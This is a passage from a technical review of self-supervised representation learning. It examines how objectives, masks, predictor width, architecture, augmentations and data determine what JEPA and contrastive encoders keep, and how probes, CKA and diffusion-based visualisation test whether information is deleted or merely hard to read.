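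The loss allows this failure. Suppose the encoder copies a few values of the fixed noise and the predictor passes its input through unchanged. The prediction is then always exact, and because the noise differs between sequences, the terms that prevent collapse are also satisfied. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible, but the representation contains nothing about the dot. Sobal and colleagues suspect that a JEPA trained on dashboard video might similarly learn cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other drivers. Grouping methods take the same kind of shortcut when they match crops of an image by their shared colours, much as the JEPA here relies on noise shared across time.

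*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) cites two findings from 2026 that suggest the problem isn't confined to moving dots. Enigma Team found that even a small pattern took over most of the representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence. Karmann and colleagues trained a JEPA on the video game Pong and found that it encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. What counts as slow depends on the time between frames, so a developer can change which features the model keeps by sampling the video at a different rate.

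### Masks that leave no shortcut

A single photograph has no slow features, but some of its parts can be predicted from neighbouring patches. In I-JEPA, the choice of mask determines how much the network can predict this way. Xie and Alanwar tested the effect in 151 pretraining runs on images and video. For the image experiments, they trained a small vision transformer on 126,689 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using eight mask shapes. Every shape hid 92 patches and left the same 76 visible, so only the arrangement of the hidden patches varied.

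The table gives linear-probe accuracy for six of the eight shapes. The last column shows results for the same encoder and masks with pixels as the target.

| Hidden region | Latent target | Pixel target |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal strips, one patch tall | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Patches scattered at random | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve small blocks | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 65.3% | 59.1% |
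| One block | 62.9% | 58.3% |

Strips cover as much area as blocks and are just as connected, yet they did no better than scattered patches. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the strips' lack of depth. Every patch in a thin strip lies next to visible ones, so simple interpolation can fill in much of the strip, whereas a square hole can hide a broad pattern entirely. They tested three inpainting algorithms that learn nothing about objects and confirmed that the strips and scattered patches were the easiest to restore.

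They also changed only the placement of the blocks. For each photograph, they drew 16 placements of four blocks. One run in each pair used the placement that hid the most content that interpolation could not recover, and the other used the placement that hid the least. Hiding the most was better in all five pairs, by 6.5 points on average.

Across all eight mask shapes, accuracy varied by 25.1 points with latent targets and by 6.8 with pixel targets. Predicting representations produced better features than pixel reconstruction with the right masks, but its accuracy was 10 to 14 points lower with easy masks. This complicates LeCun's case, because it shows that predicting representations does not by itself lead to abstract features.

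The difference probably arises because the targets, unlike pixels, change during training. If interpolation is enough to predict them, training doesn't push the encoder to represent objects. The target encoder follows the encoder, so its outputs come to contain mostly what interpolation can predict, and interpolation remains enough.

To test the explanation, Xie and Alanwar took the finished target encoder from a four-block run, froze it, and trained new encoders to predict its outputs. With the usual moving target, random masks gave 42.1% and four blocks gave 61.2%, a gap of 19 points. With the frozen target, they gave 67.3% and 68.8%, a gap of 1.5. Before training, Xie and Alanwar had decided that a gap of 8 points or less would support the explanation and a gap of 15 or more would count against it.

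This is good evidence that the mask acts through the target. It is weaker evidence that masks stop mattering once the target is fixed, since the frozen encoder was trained with block masks and could pass on their benefit. Xie and Alanwar did not try a frozen encoder trained with scattered masks. They also ran most settings only twice, and their account failed on spectrograms, which are images of sound.

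Yamada and Tsai (2026) saw the same sensitivity on the full ImageNet dataset in *PhiJEPA*. They reached 72.1% accuracy with a linear probe when they hid one large block plus a few scattered patches, but 50.2% when they scattered all the targets.

Larger holes are not always better, because the network can only guess at a hidden patch that is far from anything visible. When Xie and Alanwar used the block masks of V-JEPA, the video version of I-JEPA, making 100 of the hidden patches inside the blocks visible raised action-recognition accuracy from 36.0% to 48.7%. Hiding entire frames worked worst, since the frames before and after reveal most of the content.

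The masks also changed how much fine detail the encoder kept. As the masks hid more content that interpolation couldn't recover, class accuracy tended to rise, while a linear regression predicted pixel colours from the patch vectors less accurately. LeCun had predicted this trade of fine detail for content, and whether it happened depended on the mask.

### A traffic light worth keeping

Information that is hard to predict can still matter for choosing an action, as a traffic light does for a driver. Levy and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Pendharkar placed a randomly changing visual cue in front of a predictable background. The cue determined which action earned a reward, but a probe could barely recover it from the JEPA's representation. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a representation can be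 enough to predict future observations and still lack what an agent needs to choose an action.

Levy and colleagues accept that a JEPA drops a cue like Pendharkar's, which predicts nothing else in the scene. But a real traffic light predicts whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop. They argue that earlier theories went wrong by scoring each feature separately, whereas a JEPA in effect selects among sets of features.

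Let $S$ be a set of features and $Y_t(S)$ their values at time $t$. Under idealised training, the representation holds the set

$$S^{\star}\in\arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

whose present values carry the most information about its own future values. They call this set the predictive closure. A set is feasible if the encoder can represent it and its entropy exactly fills the room available.

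The loss term that prevents collapse, such as the one in LeJEPA, pushes every encoder's output towards the same distribution, so all encoders have the same entropy $H(Z_{t+1})$. The information that one representation $Z_t$ carries about the next is $H(Z_{t+1})-H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$, so it can change only through $H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$. If the prediction errors are Gaussian, with the same variance in every coordinate, a smaller squared error always means a smaller $H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$ and therefore more information. Without that assumption, lowering the error only raises a lower bound on the information.

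The uncertainty that remains about a set's future, given its present values, also has two parts. Levy and colleagues call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the whole scene were known. The second part, predictive leakage, is the uncertainty that knowing the rest of the scene would remove.

Suppose the light $L$ takes one of two colours with equal probability, independently at each step. The cyclist $C$ copies the light's last colour, so $C_{t+1}=L_t$. Two neon signs, $D$ and $E$, are each on or off and flip with probability 0.2 at each step. The representation can hold two bits, and the table gives the score in bits for each pair of variables.

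| Pair kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Information about its own future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two signs | 1.44 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cyclist and one sign | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Light and one sign | 1.72 | 0 | 0.28 |

A traffic light's next colour can only be guessed, but its present colour determines what a cyclist does next.

Ranking the features one at a time gives a different answer. The current value of a sign carries 0.28 bits about its own next value, while the light and the cyclist carry none about theirs, so this ranking selects the two signs. Scoring each feature by how well the whole scene predicts it instead puts the cyclist first with 1 bit, then the signs, with the light still last. Keeping the cyclist and a sign would be a poor choice, because the cyclist is unpredictable without the light.

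Squared error gives the same winner. If each bit is +1 or −1, the light contributes an error of 1 and the cyclist 0, for a total of 1. The best guess for a sign is 0.6 times its current value, which leaves an error of 0.64 for each sign and 1.28 for the pair. Squared error also distinguishes between codes that have the same mutual information. Storing the light and whether the light and cyclist match keeps the same two bits of information as storing the light and the cyclist, but neither number can be predicted from the last step, so the error doubles to 2.

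A representation can drop the light even if the traffic stays the same. Signs that flip less often carry more information about their own future, and below a flip rate of about 0.11 they carry more than the light and cyclist do. Measured by squared error, the signs become the better choice below about 0.15. The theory's threshold is lower because it assumes equal errors in every coordinate, while here all of the light-and-cyclist error falls on the light.

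Levy and colleagues tested the idea on collages of small photographs, using a representation of only three numbers so that features had to compete. In the first experiment, each collage contained two photographs and a patch that was red or green with equal probability. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$ the patch's colour determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. As $q$ rose from 0 to 1, a probe read the patch's colour from the representation more and more accurately, although the next colour was always random.

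Two further experiments showed features losing out to competitors:

- In a collage with two pairs of photographs, the photographs in each pair sometimes copied each other from one step to the next. Making one of these copies more reliable shifted the representation towards that pair and away from the other, whose own behaviour had not changed.
- Enlarging one group from 2 to 16 photographs, with the average reliability of copying held constant, made the group steadily harder to read. At 16, a smaller and less predictable pair was better represented in all three runs, though with a weaker anti-collapse term this happened in only one run of three. The photographs also got smaller on the canvas as the group grew, which may have made them harder to recognise.

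The theory also suggests an indirect way to make an encoder keep a feature. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph of a pair, the other became almost as readable, even though the loss didn't include it. They made only one run for each setting. Giving the first photograph directly to the predictor also made the other more readable, if the copying between them was reliable enough. In the competing pair, however, one photograph became more readable and the other less so, which predictive closure doesn't explain.

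These experiments support the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but in systems built to make that effect visible. Levy and colleagues leave measuring its size in large models trained on natural video to future work. A vision transformer with 768 numbers for every patch has much more room than a representation with three numbers, so it may be able to encode both the light and the signs.

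### The width of the predictor

The theory assumes the predictor can compute the best guess. I-JEPA's predictor is deliberately small, with half the encoder's width and depth when the encoder is ViT-Base. *Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) tested whether a small predictor affects what an outside reader can extract from the representation.

Kakati simulated images of overlapping patterns, each with a known position, energy and shape. The two views in each training pair showed the same patterns with the same shapes, but the simulator sampled their grain separately. Shape was therefore visible only through noise, as quantities of interest often are in scientific images. After training small encoders, Kakati fitted a probe to predict shape from their representations and scored the probe by how much lower its error was than that of a constant guess.

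With the default predictor, I-JEPA's median score was about 40% of the score for the grouping method SimCLR. Five of the six I-JEPA runs scored below every SimCLR run and every BYOL run that had not collapsed. When the predictor was as wide as the encoder, all six I-JEPA runs scored above all the others. Making the predictor deeper instead of wider helped as much in only three of the six runs. The effect held up reasonably well under three other probes.

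Kakati hypothesises that a small predictor favours features that are easy to predict and crowds out a faint one. The results for energy fit this, since energy was also shared between the views, and the default I-JEPA reached 81% of SimCLR's score on it. One result fits less well. When the simulator drew a new shape for each view, so that the views no longer shared it, shape became more readable in five of the six I-JEPA runs. If the encoder keeps what one view predicts about the other, shape should have become less readable.

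An untrained encoder with random weights had a median score of 0.310 on shape, higher than every trained encoder. That score corresponds to removing a little under half of the constant guess's error. Training with any of the objectives made shape harder to read, so comparing them shows which one reduced its readability least. Kakati could not determine whether training removed the information or only rearranged it.

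The best predictor width may depend on the later task. In the original I-JEPA paper's ablations, a narrower predictor did better on downstream tests, whereas Kakati's encoders needed a wide one to keep a faint physical quantity readable.

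## The case that architecture, augmentations and data decide more

Shape was easier to read from Kakati's untrained encoder than from any trained one, so architecture alone can make information readable. Sceptics of the argument for objectives think such effects are much more common. They accept that something must make a network keep some information over the rest, but they attribute most of that preference to architecture, augmentations and training data.

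### Equal loss, opposite results

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) criticize theories like the spectral account of HaoChen and colleagues. These theories bound a linear probe's error using the images, the augmentations and the value of the loss, without accounting for the type of network that reached that loss.

To show what this leaves out, they build a dataset in which each input is a list of $D$ numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first $k$. To make a view, the augmentation draws a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the other $D-k$ numbers by it. This looks like an ideal augmentation, because it changes only the numbers that don't affect the label.

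But multiplying by a positive number never changes its sign, so an encoder that can compute signs can remove the augmentation's effect and build perfectly invariant features from the irrelevant numbers as easily as from the relevant ones. The first two encoders in the table are constructions, and both reach the lowest possible loss. The other three were trained.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
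|---|---|---|
| Best construction | 4.939 | 100% |
| Worst construction | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder had the worst loss of the three trained encoders and the best accuracy. The stability score $\lambda$ from the spectral account explains why. A linear encoder can't compute signs, so an irrelevant number changes size from view to view, and its score is

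$$\lambda=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2]}=\frac{1/4}{1/3}=0.75$$

The relevant numbers score 1, so a linear encoder with $k$ outputs keeps exactly those numbers. For an encoder that can compute signs, the irrelevant numbers also score 1, so the loss favours neither group.

Saunshi and colleagues then prove that the same thing can happen in any collection where no two images can produce the same view. The proof has three steps:

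1. Give all views of an image the average of their vectors. This cannot raise the loss.
2. Shuffle the vectors among the images, so that a dog may receive a vector that belonged to a car. The loss stays the same, because it only compares vectors with one another and every image is equally likely to come up.
3. Count the possible labellings. The number of ways to give one label to half of $N$ images grows almost as fast as $2^N$, while a linear classifier on $d$ numbers can produce only about $N^d$ labellings. When $d$ is small compared with $N$, some shuffle leaves the labels far from anything a linear classifier can produce.

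With a million images and 2,048 outputs, the formula in the proof gives an error of at least 38% for the worst shuffle, compared with 50% for guessing. The scrambled codes that ruled out mutual information as an explanation therefore rule out the contrastive loss too. HaoChen and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee when no views overlap, because their graph then splits into one piece per image, so $\rho$ is 0 and $\alpha/\rho^2$ is infinite.

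Saunshi and colleagues tested whether ordinary augmentations come close to this situation. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the class's 5,000 photographs a new view came from. Accuracy was above 99.5% with both the full SimCLR augmentations and weaker ones. The chains of overlapping bulldogs in the spectral account may therefore hardly exist in a collection of this size. However, the spectral theory concerns all possible photographs, and a larger collection would contain more near-duplicates.

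They also trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR: a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines patches without convolution or attention. All three behaved similarly with the full set of augmentations, but removing random cropping or flipping made them differ. The differences were largest when the researchers added a few pseudorandom "hash" pixels to each photograph, which identified the photograph in every view. The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their downstream accuracy was close to guessing. The ResNet did not use the extra pixels and had good downstream accuracy, even though it was far from minimising the loss.

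Text gave similar results. On news articles in four topics, with views made by dropping 30% of the words, an encoder that averages word vectors classified about 90% correctly. A transformer reached a very low contrastive loss but failed at the classification task. When the views were halves of an article, a recurrent network failed too. Both recovered once the complete article could also serve as a view. That is hard to explain if contrastive learning works because views overlap, since this change makes overlap less likely.

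Those who think the objective matters more can object that hash pixels are contrived and that the architectures hardly differed under the standard augmentations. But Saunshi and colleagues also trained a slightly modified ResNet adversarially with the standard augmentations, and it reached a low contrastive loss but poor accuracy. Bad solutions therefore exist for realistic views, although ordinary training did not find them.

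### Clusters a network can express

The linear encoder succeeded because it could not represent the harmful features. HaoChen and Ma turn this into a general theory. They divide all possible views into clusters and ask for three things. A pair of views from one image should rarely fall in two different clusters, and $\alpha$ is the probability that it does. The network must be able to output which cluster a view belongs to. And it must be unable to split any cluster into well-separated parts, which they measure by a number $\beta$ that is 0 if a perfect split is possible. They call such groups minimal implementable clusters. If the encoder has as many outputs as there are clusters, a linear readout can reach a squared error of at most

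$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the shares of the data in the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equal clusters, $\alpha=0.005$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.05. An unrestricted network could separate every photograph from every other, which would make $\beta$ zero and the bound useless.

Restricting the encoder can greatly reduce the number of outputs it needs. For a variant of the dataset of signs with 20 numbers, 3 of them relevant, a linear encoder needs 3 outputs to solve any task that depends on one relevant number. An unrestricted encoder with as many as 524,288 outputs can minimise the same loss and still be useless for these tasks. Convolution helps similarly when the informative part of an input can appear anywhere. If the input has 100 numbers and the informative stretch has 3, a convolutional network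 needs 8 outputs, whereas a fully connected one can fail with any number of outputs below 400.

To see whether real networks have such limits, HaoChen and Ma trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and measured how much their best features changed between views, with 0 meaning no change. A ResNet-101 scored 0.053 with 10 features and 0.459 with 300. A vision transformer went from 0.072 to 0.389, and a ResNet-18 from 0.131 to 0.521. All could divide the images into a few stable groups but not into hundreds, which the ResNet-18 was least able to do. The scores depend on training, so a high score could also mean that training missed a good set of features the network could have represented.

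Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, reach a similar conclusion by studying when a contrastive encoder recovers the hidden variables that generated its inputs, which they model as a point on a sphere. They prove that if a second view can fall anywhere on the sphere, with points near the first view more likely, the lowest loss requires a faithful copy of the sphere, up to rotation or reflection. If the views always share some coordinates, a distorted copy achieves a lower loss than any faithful one, because compressing the coordinates that vary brings the two views closer together and barely reduces uniformity.

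In their experiments, a generic network recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly when every coordinate varied, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for five different generating functions. With one coordinate held fixed, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions, and to 0.72 for the fifth. A corrected loss, whose negatives share the fixed coordinate with the input, raised the four low scores to between 0.60 and 0.65. For four of the five functions, the researchers could replace the generic network with one built to invert the function, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 1.00. Building such a network requires knowing the generating function, which nobody knows for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could measure only classification accuracy. A ResNet-18 was more accurate than a vision transformer, and the transformer was more accurate than a plain fully connected network,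 under every set of augmentations. The gap between the ResNet and the plain network widened when they left out cropping.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues counted the loss of whatever varies between views as a success, because their goal was to recover only the content the views share. Their result is compatible with the other one, which is about recovering everything.

### Augmentations against algorithms

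In *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024) ask what produced the gains reported for new grouping methods. These methods usually came with new augmentations or larger networks as well as new losses, so their published scores could not show which change had helped. The researchers reimplemented six methods in one framework and trained each with five sets of augmentations, from random crops alone to multi-crop, which adds small crops of each photograph. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

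| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo v2 | SwAV | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 43.6 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 | 65.1 |
| Crops and colour | 65.4 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR's set | 68.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 74.2 |
| BYOL's set | 69.5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| Multi-crop | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

*Augmentations vs Algorithms: What Works in Self-Supervised Learning* attributes about 5 points of the accuracy improvement from early methods such as SimCLR to later ones such as DINO to augmentations, 2.3 to larger models and 2.1 to algorithms. Of the 2.1 points from algorithms, 1.8 come from the slowly updated copy of the encoder and 0.3 from the predictor. New losses and prediction networks often changed accuracy by less than one point.

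The table also contains evidence against this view, because the effect of augmentations depends strongly on the method. DINO was the worst of the six methods with SimCLR's augmentations and the best with multi-crop. With crops alone, BYOL scored 65.8% and SwAV 21.4%. A single number for the effect of augmentations averages over these differences.

The comparison also covers only methods that match views, not masked reconstruction or latent prediction. The most important point for the argument that objectives decide may be that it counts the choice of views as part of the objective, while Morningstar and colleagues count it separately. Their results support giving less credit to the loss formula and more to the views.

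### Do capable models converge anyway?

The objective could also matter little for good models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models get better at downstream tasks, their representations approach a shared one, regardless of their objective or whether they learned from images or text.

Their measure compares nearest neighbours. If two models each list the ten photographs most similar to the red car, and four appear on both lists, their agreement for the red car is 0.4. The average over many photographs gives the models' similarity. The main evidence is that models with better task performance resemble each other more, even across images and text. Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to the increasingly general tasks that models perform, and partly to the models' inductive biases.

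Two models might agree on one collection of images and disagree on another, so the convergence could partly reflect which datasets researchers use for testing. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, examined this with 64 vision models and 23 datasets. They mostly measured similarity with linear centred kernel alignment,

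$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z,W)=\frac{\|Z^\top W\|_F^2}{\|Z^\top Z\|_F\,\|W^\top W\|_F}$$

where $Z$ and $W$ hold the two models' representations of the same images, one row per image, with the average subtracted. The value is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. For every pair of datasets, they then correlated the similarities of all model pairs. If three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 on everyday photographs and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on satellite images, the correlation is 1, because the pattern carries over even though every value has dropped.

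The training objective had a large effect on how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets, while architecture and model size did not appear to be major factors. Similarities between self-supervised models were more consistent than those between models trained on labels or on pairs of images and text. Models also grouped most distinctly by objective, and image-text models were the most alike. Similarity varied most across datasets for pairs of models that were moderately similar. The link between similarity and differences in task performance was strong for datasets covering a single domain and consistently weak for specialised ones such as medical images.

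The finding counts against the claim that convergence happens irrespective of the objective. It is weaker evidence that grouping, reconstruction and latent prediction lead to different representations, because Ciernik and colleagues put all self-supervised models into one category. Shekhar and colleagues, who compared DINO, MoCo v3 and masked autoencoders directly, did find that the models' representations separated by kind of objective. Two models can also differ by the same amount on every dataset, so consistency across datasets doesn't show that their representations are similar. The study used 64 existing models, so their objectives, architectures, sizes and training data were often correlated.

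### Rankings of objectives on a different network

A cleaner test is to train several architectures with each objective and check whether the same objective is best for all of them. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, did this for graphs, where the inputs are items joined by links. In Cora, one of their datasets, the items are scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to name each paper's subject. They tested eight objectives on three architectures: a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a graph transformer and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which averages over neighbours.

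On Cora, the objective BGRL beat another, AFGRL, with the GCN and lost to it with the GIN. To compare complete rankings, Copetti and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau_b$, which without ties is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs of objectives that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the pairs they put in opposite orders. Eight objectives form 28 pairs, so a value of 0.57 means that about six pairs have swapped. The table covers six datasets, except for its last row, which covers two.

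| What changes | Agreement between rankings | Pairs swapped, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe | 0.93 (median) | about 1 |
| Linear probe to nearest neighbours | 0.79 (median) | about 3 |
| The architecture | 0.57 (median) | about 6 |
| Optimiser and learning rate, tuned for each objective | 0.43 to 0.86 | 8 to 2 |

Chance variation between training runs does not explain the disagreement between architectures. In 15 of 18 comparisons, rankings of the objectives agreed clearly less across architectures than between two halves of a single architecture's runs. But a change in ranking can matter little in practice. On one dataset of shopping items, the eight objectives scored within a point of each other on the GCN.

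The training recipe distorted the rankings as much as the architecture did. With the transformer on Cora, tuning moved GraphMAE, a masked reconstruction method, from seventh place to second. Under the shared recipe, its accuracy had peaked within the first 75 steps and then fallen by over ten points by step 300. Anyone ranking the methods with only that recipe would have attributed GraphMAE's low accuracy to its objective rather than to a poor learning rate or too many steps.

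The study's results also cast doubt on how much pretraining adds. On Cora, a GCN with random weights reached 73.2%, and the eight pretrained versions averaged 80.1%. Mixing each paper's word features with those of its neighbours twice, with no trained encoder, gave 82.0%. When the objective and its settings were chosen on validation data, GraphCL, a contrastive method, beat the simple mixing by 1.7 points on both Cora and PubMed, another citation dataset. Averages over objectives therefore understate what a well-chosen objective can do.

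The measured gain from pretraining can be partly an artefact of the test. On a dataset of computer science authors, the gain was 9.6 points with a linear probe trained for 100 steps. Copetti and colleagues then multiplied each representation by a single positive number, so that the pretrained and untrained ones had the same average length, and the gain fell to 1.2 points. Rescaling does not reduce what a linear classifier could learn, but it made the untrained representation much easier to fit in 100 steps.

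An older result from photographs suggests the opposite. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers naming the shape, among those naming either the shape or the texture. The study trained both AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50 with each of three objectives.

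| Objective | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Classification with labels | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| Exemplar (matching augmented copies) | 29.9% | 14.4% |

Predicting rotation ranked first on both networks. The other two objectives were nearly tied on AlexNet but clearly separated on ResNet-50. Judged only by how often a network named the correct shape, all three objectives rank in the same order on both networks. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the effects of objective and architecture are largely independent.

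Three objectives give only three pairs to compare, so this is a much weaker test of stability than the graph study. It also ranks objectives by feature preference, whereas the graph study ranks them by accuracy. A preference for shape can follow fairly directly from what an objective such as rotation prediction requires, while accuracy also depends on how well each network trains. Both results can therefore hold, because an objective may lead different networks to prefer the same kind of feature without being the best choice for each of them.

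Augmentation and training length together influenced shape bias more than the objective did. SimCLR gave a shape bias of 37.0% on ResNet-50, but a network trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, nearly double the 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, keeping the crops large and training for longer raised the shape bias of a label-trained ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points. Replacing convolution with attention hardly changed shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

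## Is the missing information deleted or only hard to read?

Much of the evidence that an objective discards information consists of low scores on a linear probe. A low score could mean either that the encoder deleted a property or that it only made the property hard to read, so Kakati could not tell whether training had removed shape information or rearranged it.

If an encoder has deleted information about which way a car faces, a developer who needs it must pretrain again or find another encoder. If the information is only hard to read, a deeper probe or an earlier layer may be enough, and the claim that objectives decide what a representation keeps holds only for usable information.

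Probes can prove that information is present, but they can't prove that it is absent. Let $Z$ be the representation, $A$ the direction of the car, and $\ell$ the average log loss of a probe that predicts $A$ from $Z$. No probe can have a lower log loss than $H(A\mid Z)$, so

$$I(Z;A)\;\ge\;H(A)-\ell$$

If both directions are equally common, $H(A)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a log loss of 0.9 bits shows that the representation holds at least 0.1 bits about the direction. If a deeper probe reaches a loss of 0.2 bits, that minimum rises to 0.8 bits. A probe that does no better than guessing shows only that the representation holds at least 0 bits, which is true of every representation.

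### Three encoders, layer by layer

Shekhar and colleagues used CKA, a similarity measure, to compare the layers of three ViT-Base networks trained on ImageNet with DINO, MoCo v3 and a masked autoencoder. DINO and MoCo v3, which both match views, had very similar representations until the last three of their 12 blocks. The masked autoencoder differed strongly from both. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs, and its remaining layers resembled their second half. The differences were concentrated in the attention and normalisation layers.

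The objective mattered more than the architecture in this comparison. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that both learned by matching views had more similar representations than two vision transformers trained with different kinds of objective. Masking did not explain the difference either, because Masked Siamese Networks, which hide patches but still match views, produced representations closer to those of DINO and MoCo v3 than to the masked autoencoder's.

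However, a low CKA doesn't show whether information was deleted or only rearranged. Suppose one encoder outputs two independent features of equal variance, and another outputs the same features with one multiplied by 10. Both encoders hold the same information, and a linear classifier can do equally well on either, but their CKA is only 0.71.

The probes are more direct evidence on this question. Each probe's input was the class token, a summary vector that a vision transformer computes alongside its patch vectors. The table gives the probes' accuracy on ImageNet.

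| Encoder | Last layer | Last layer and best earlier layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.78% | 77.97% | 77.24% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.33% | 76.61% | 75.77% |
| Masked autoencoder | 67.73% | 69.53% | 70.12% |

Giving the probe earlier layers as well as the last one added almost nothing for DINO and MoCo v3, and using all the layers lowered their accuracy slightly. For the masked autoencoder, the earlier layers added 2.4 points. The probe's larger input did not cause this gain, because extra copies of the last layer did not help. A three-layer probe on the last layer alone raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy by 1.33 points. DINO and MoCo v3 gained less than half a point from a second probe layer and nothing from further ones.

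Some of the masked autoencoder's class information was therefore present but hard to read. But reading all the layers closed only about a quarter of its ten-point gap to DINO. The rest of the information may be missing, or it may be in the patch vectors, which these probes did not use. He and colleagues got a large gain from retraining only the last layer, which suggests the information is in the patch vectors, because that layer could use only what the frozen layers below it supplied.

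Shekhar and colleagues also followed the masked autoencoder through fine-tuning on labelled photographs. Its layers became highly similar to those of the pretrained MoCo v3, and the attention layers, which had differed most, changed the most. Using earlier layers no longer improved a linear probe, so the class information was now available in the last layer. The attention weights also took a straighter path to their final values than those of DINO or MoCo v3. The researchers describe this as a reorganisation of information, which is plausible, but fine-tuning could also have supplied information that the pretrained representation lacked.

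Object detection gave a different ranking. Shekhar and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a detector on their outputs for COCO photographs. The masked autoencoder scored 30.3 and MoCo v3 28.8, with a clear gap on small objects (18.7 against 15.5) and almost none on large ones. DINO scored 32.6, but only 30.0 when trained without its usual small crops. Adding intermediate layers improved detection for both kinds of objective. The encoders that match views had therefore computed more information about location than the detector could get from their last layer.

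### Generating images from a representation

A generator can show what a representation contains without researchers choosing in advance which properties to test. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. Its only information about the original photograph was the representation. They generated several images from the same representation, each starting from different noise. Properties that stay the same across the images should be in the representation, and properties that vary should be missing from it.

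An ideal generator samples from all the images that fit the representation, so the spread of a property $A$ across its samples measures $H(A\mid Z)$. If the car faces left in half of the samples, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the representation holds nothing about direction. If it faces left in 90% of them, 0.47 bits remain and the representation holds 0.53 bits about direction.

To check that the generated images were faithful, the researchers encoded them again. With DINO, the vector closest to a generated image's new vector was almost always the one used to generate it. They then examined four view-matching methods with a ResNet-50. Images generated from the 2,048-number representation differed little from one another, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. Images generated from the output of the projection head varied much more.

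They also altered the source photograph and checked whether the generated images changed too. Images generated from DINO and SimCLR representations reflected changes of scale, conversion to grey and changes to the background colour, although training had rewarded the networks for ignoring changes like these. Vertical shifts did not appear in the generated images. Images generated from the head's output kept the scale, but lost the background colour and the distinction between grey and colour photographs.

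Shekhar and colleagues applied the same method to their three encoders. Images generated from the masked autoencoder always faced the same way as the original, while those from DINO and MoCo v3 sometimes faced the opposite way. This is because DINO and MoCo v3 are trained to match photographs with their mirror images. After the masked autoencoder was fine-tuned with labels, its images sometimes faced the opposite way too.

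This is better evidence of deletion than a failed linear probe, because a diffusion model can use much more complicated cues. But a detail that varies between samples may still be in the representation, as a faint cue that the generator missed and another network could find. A detail can also stay constant without being in the representation. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, a generator will add grass whether or not the representation recorded it. Altering the source photograph avoids that problem, because the generated images can follow the change only if the representation does. The researchers also judged most of these results by eye, from a few samples per photograph.

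At a smaller scale, Bizeul and colleagues report that images reconstructed from SimCLR and VICReg representations of handwritten digits and clothing lost style information such as orientation.

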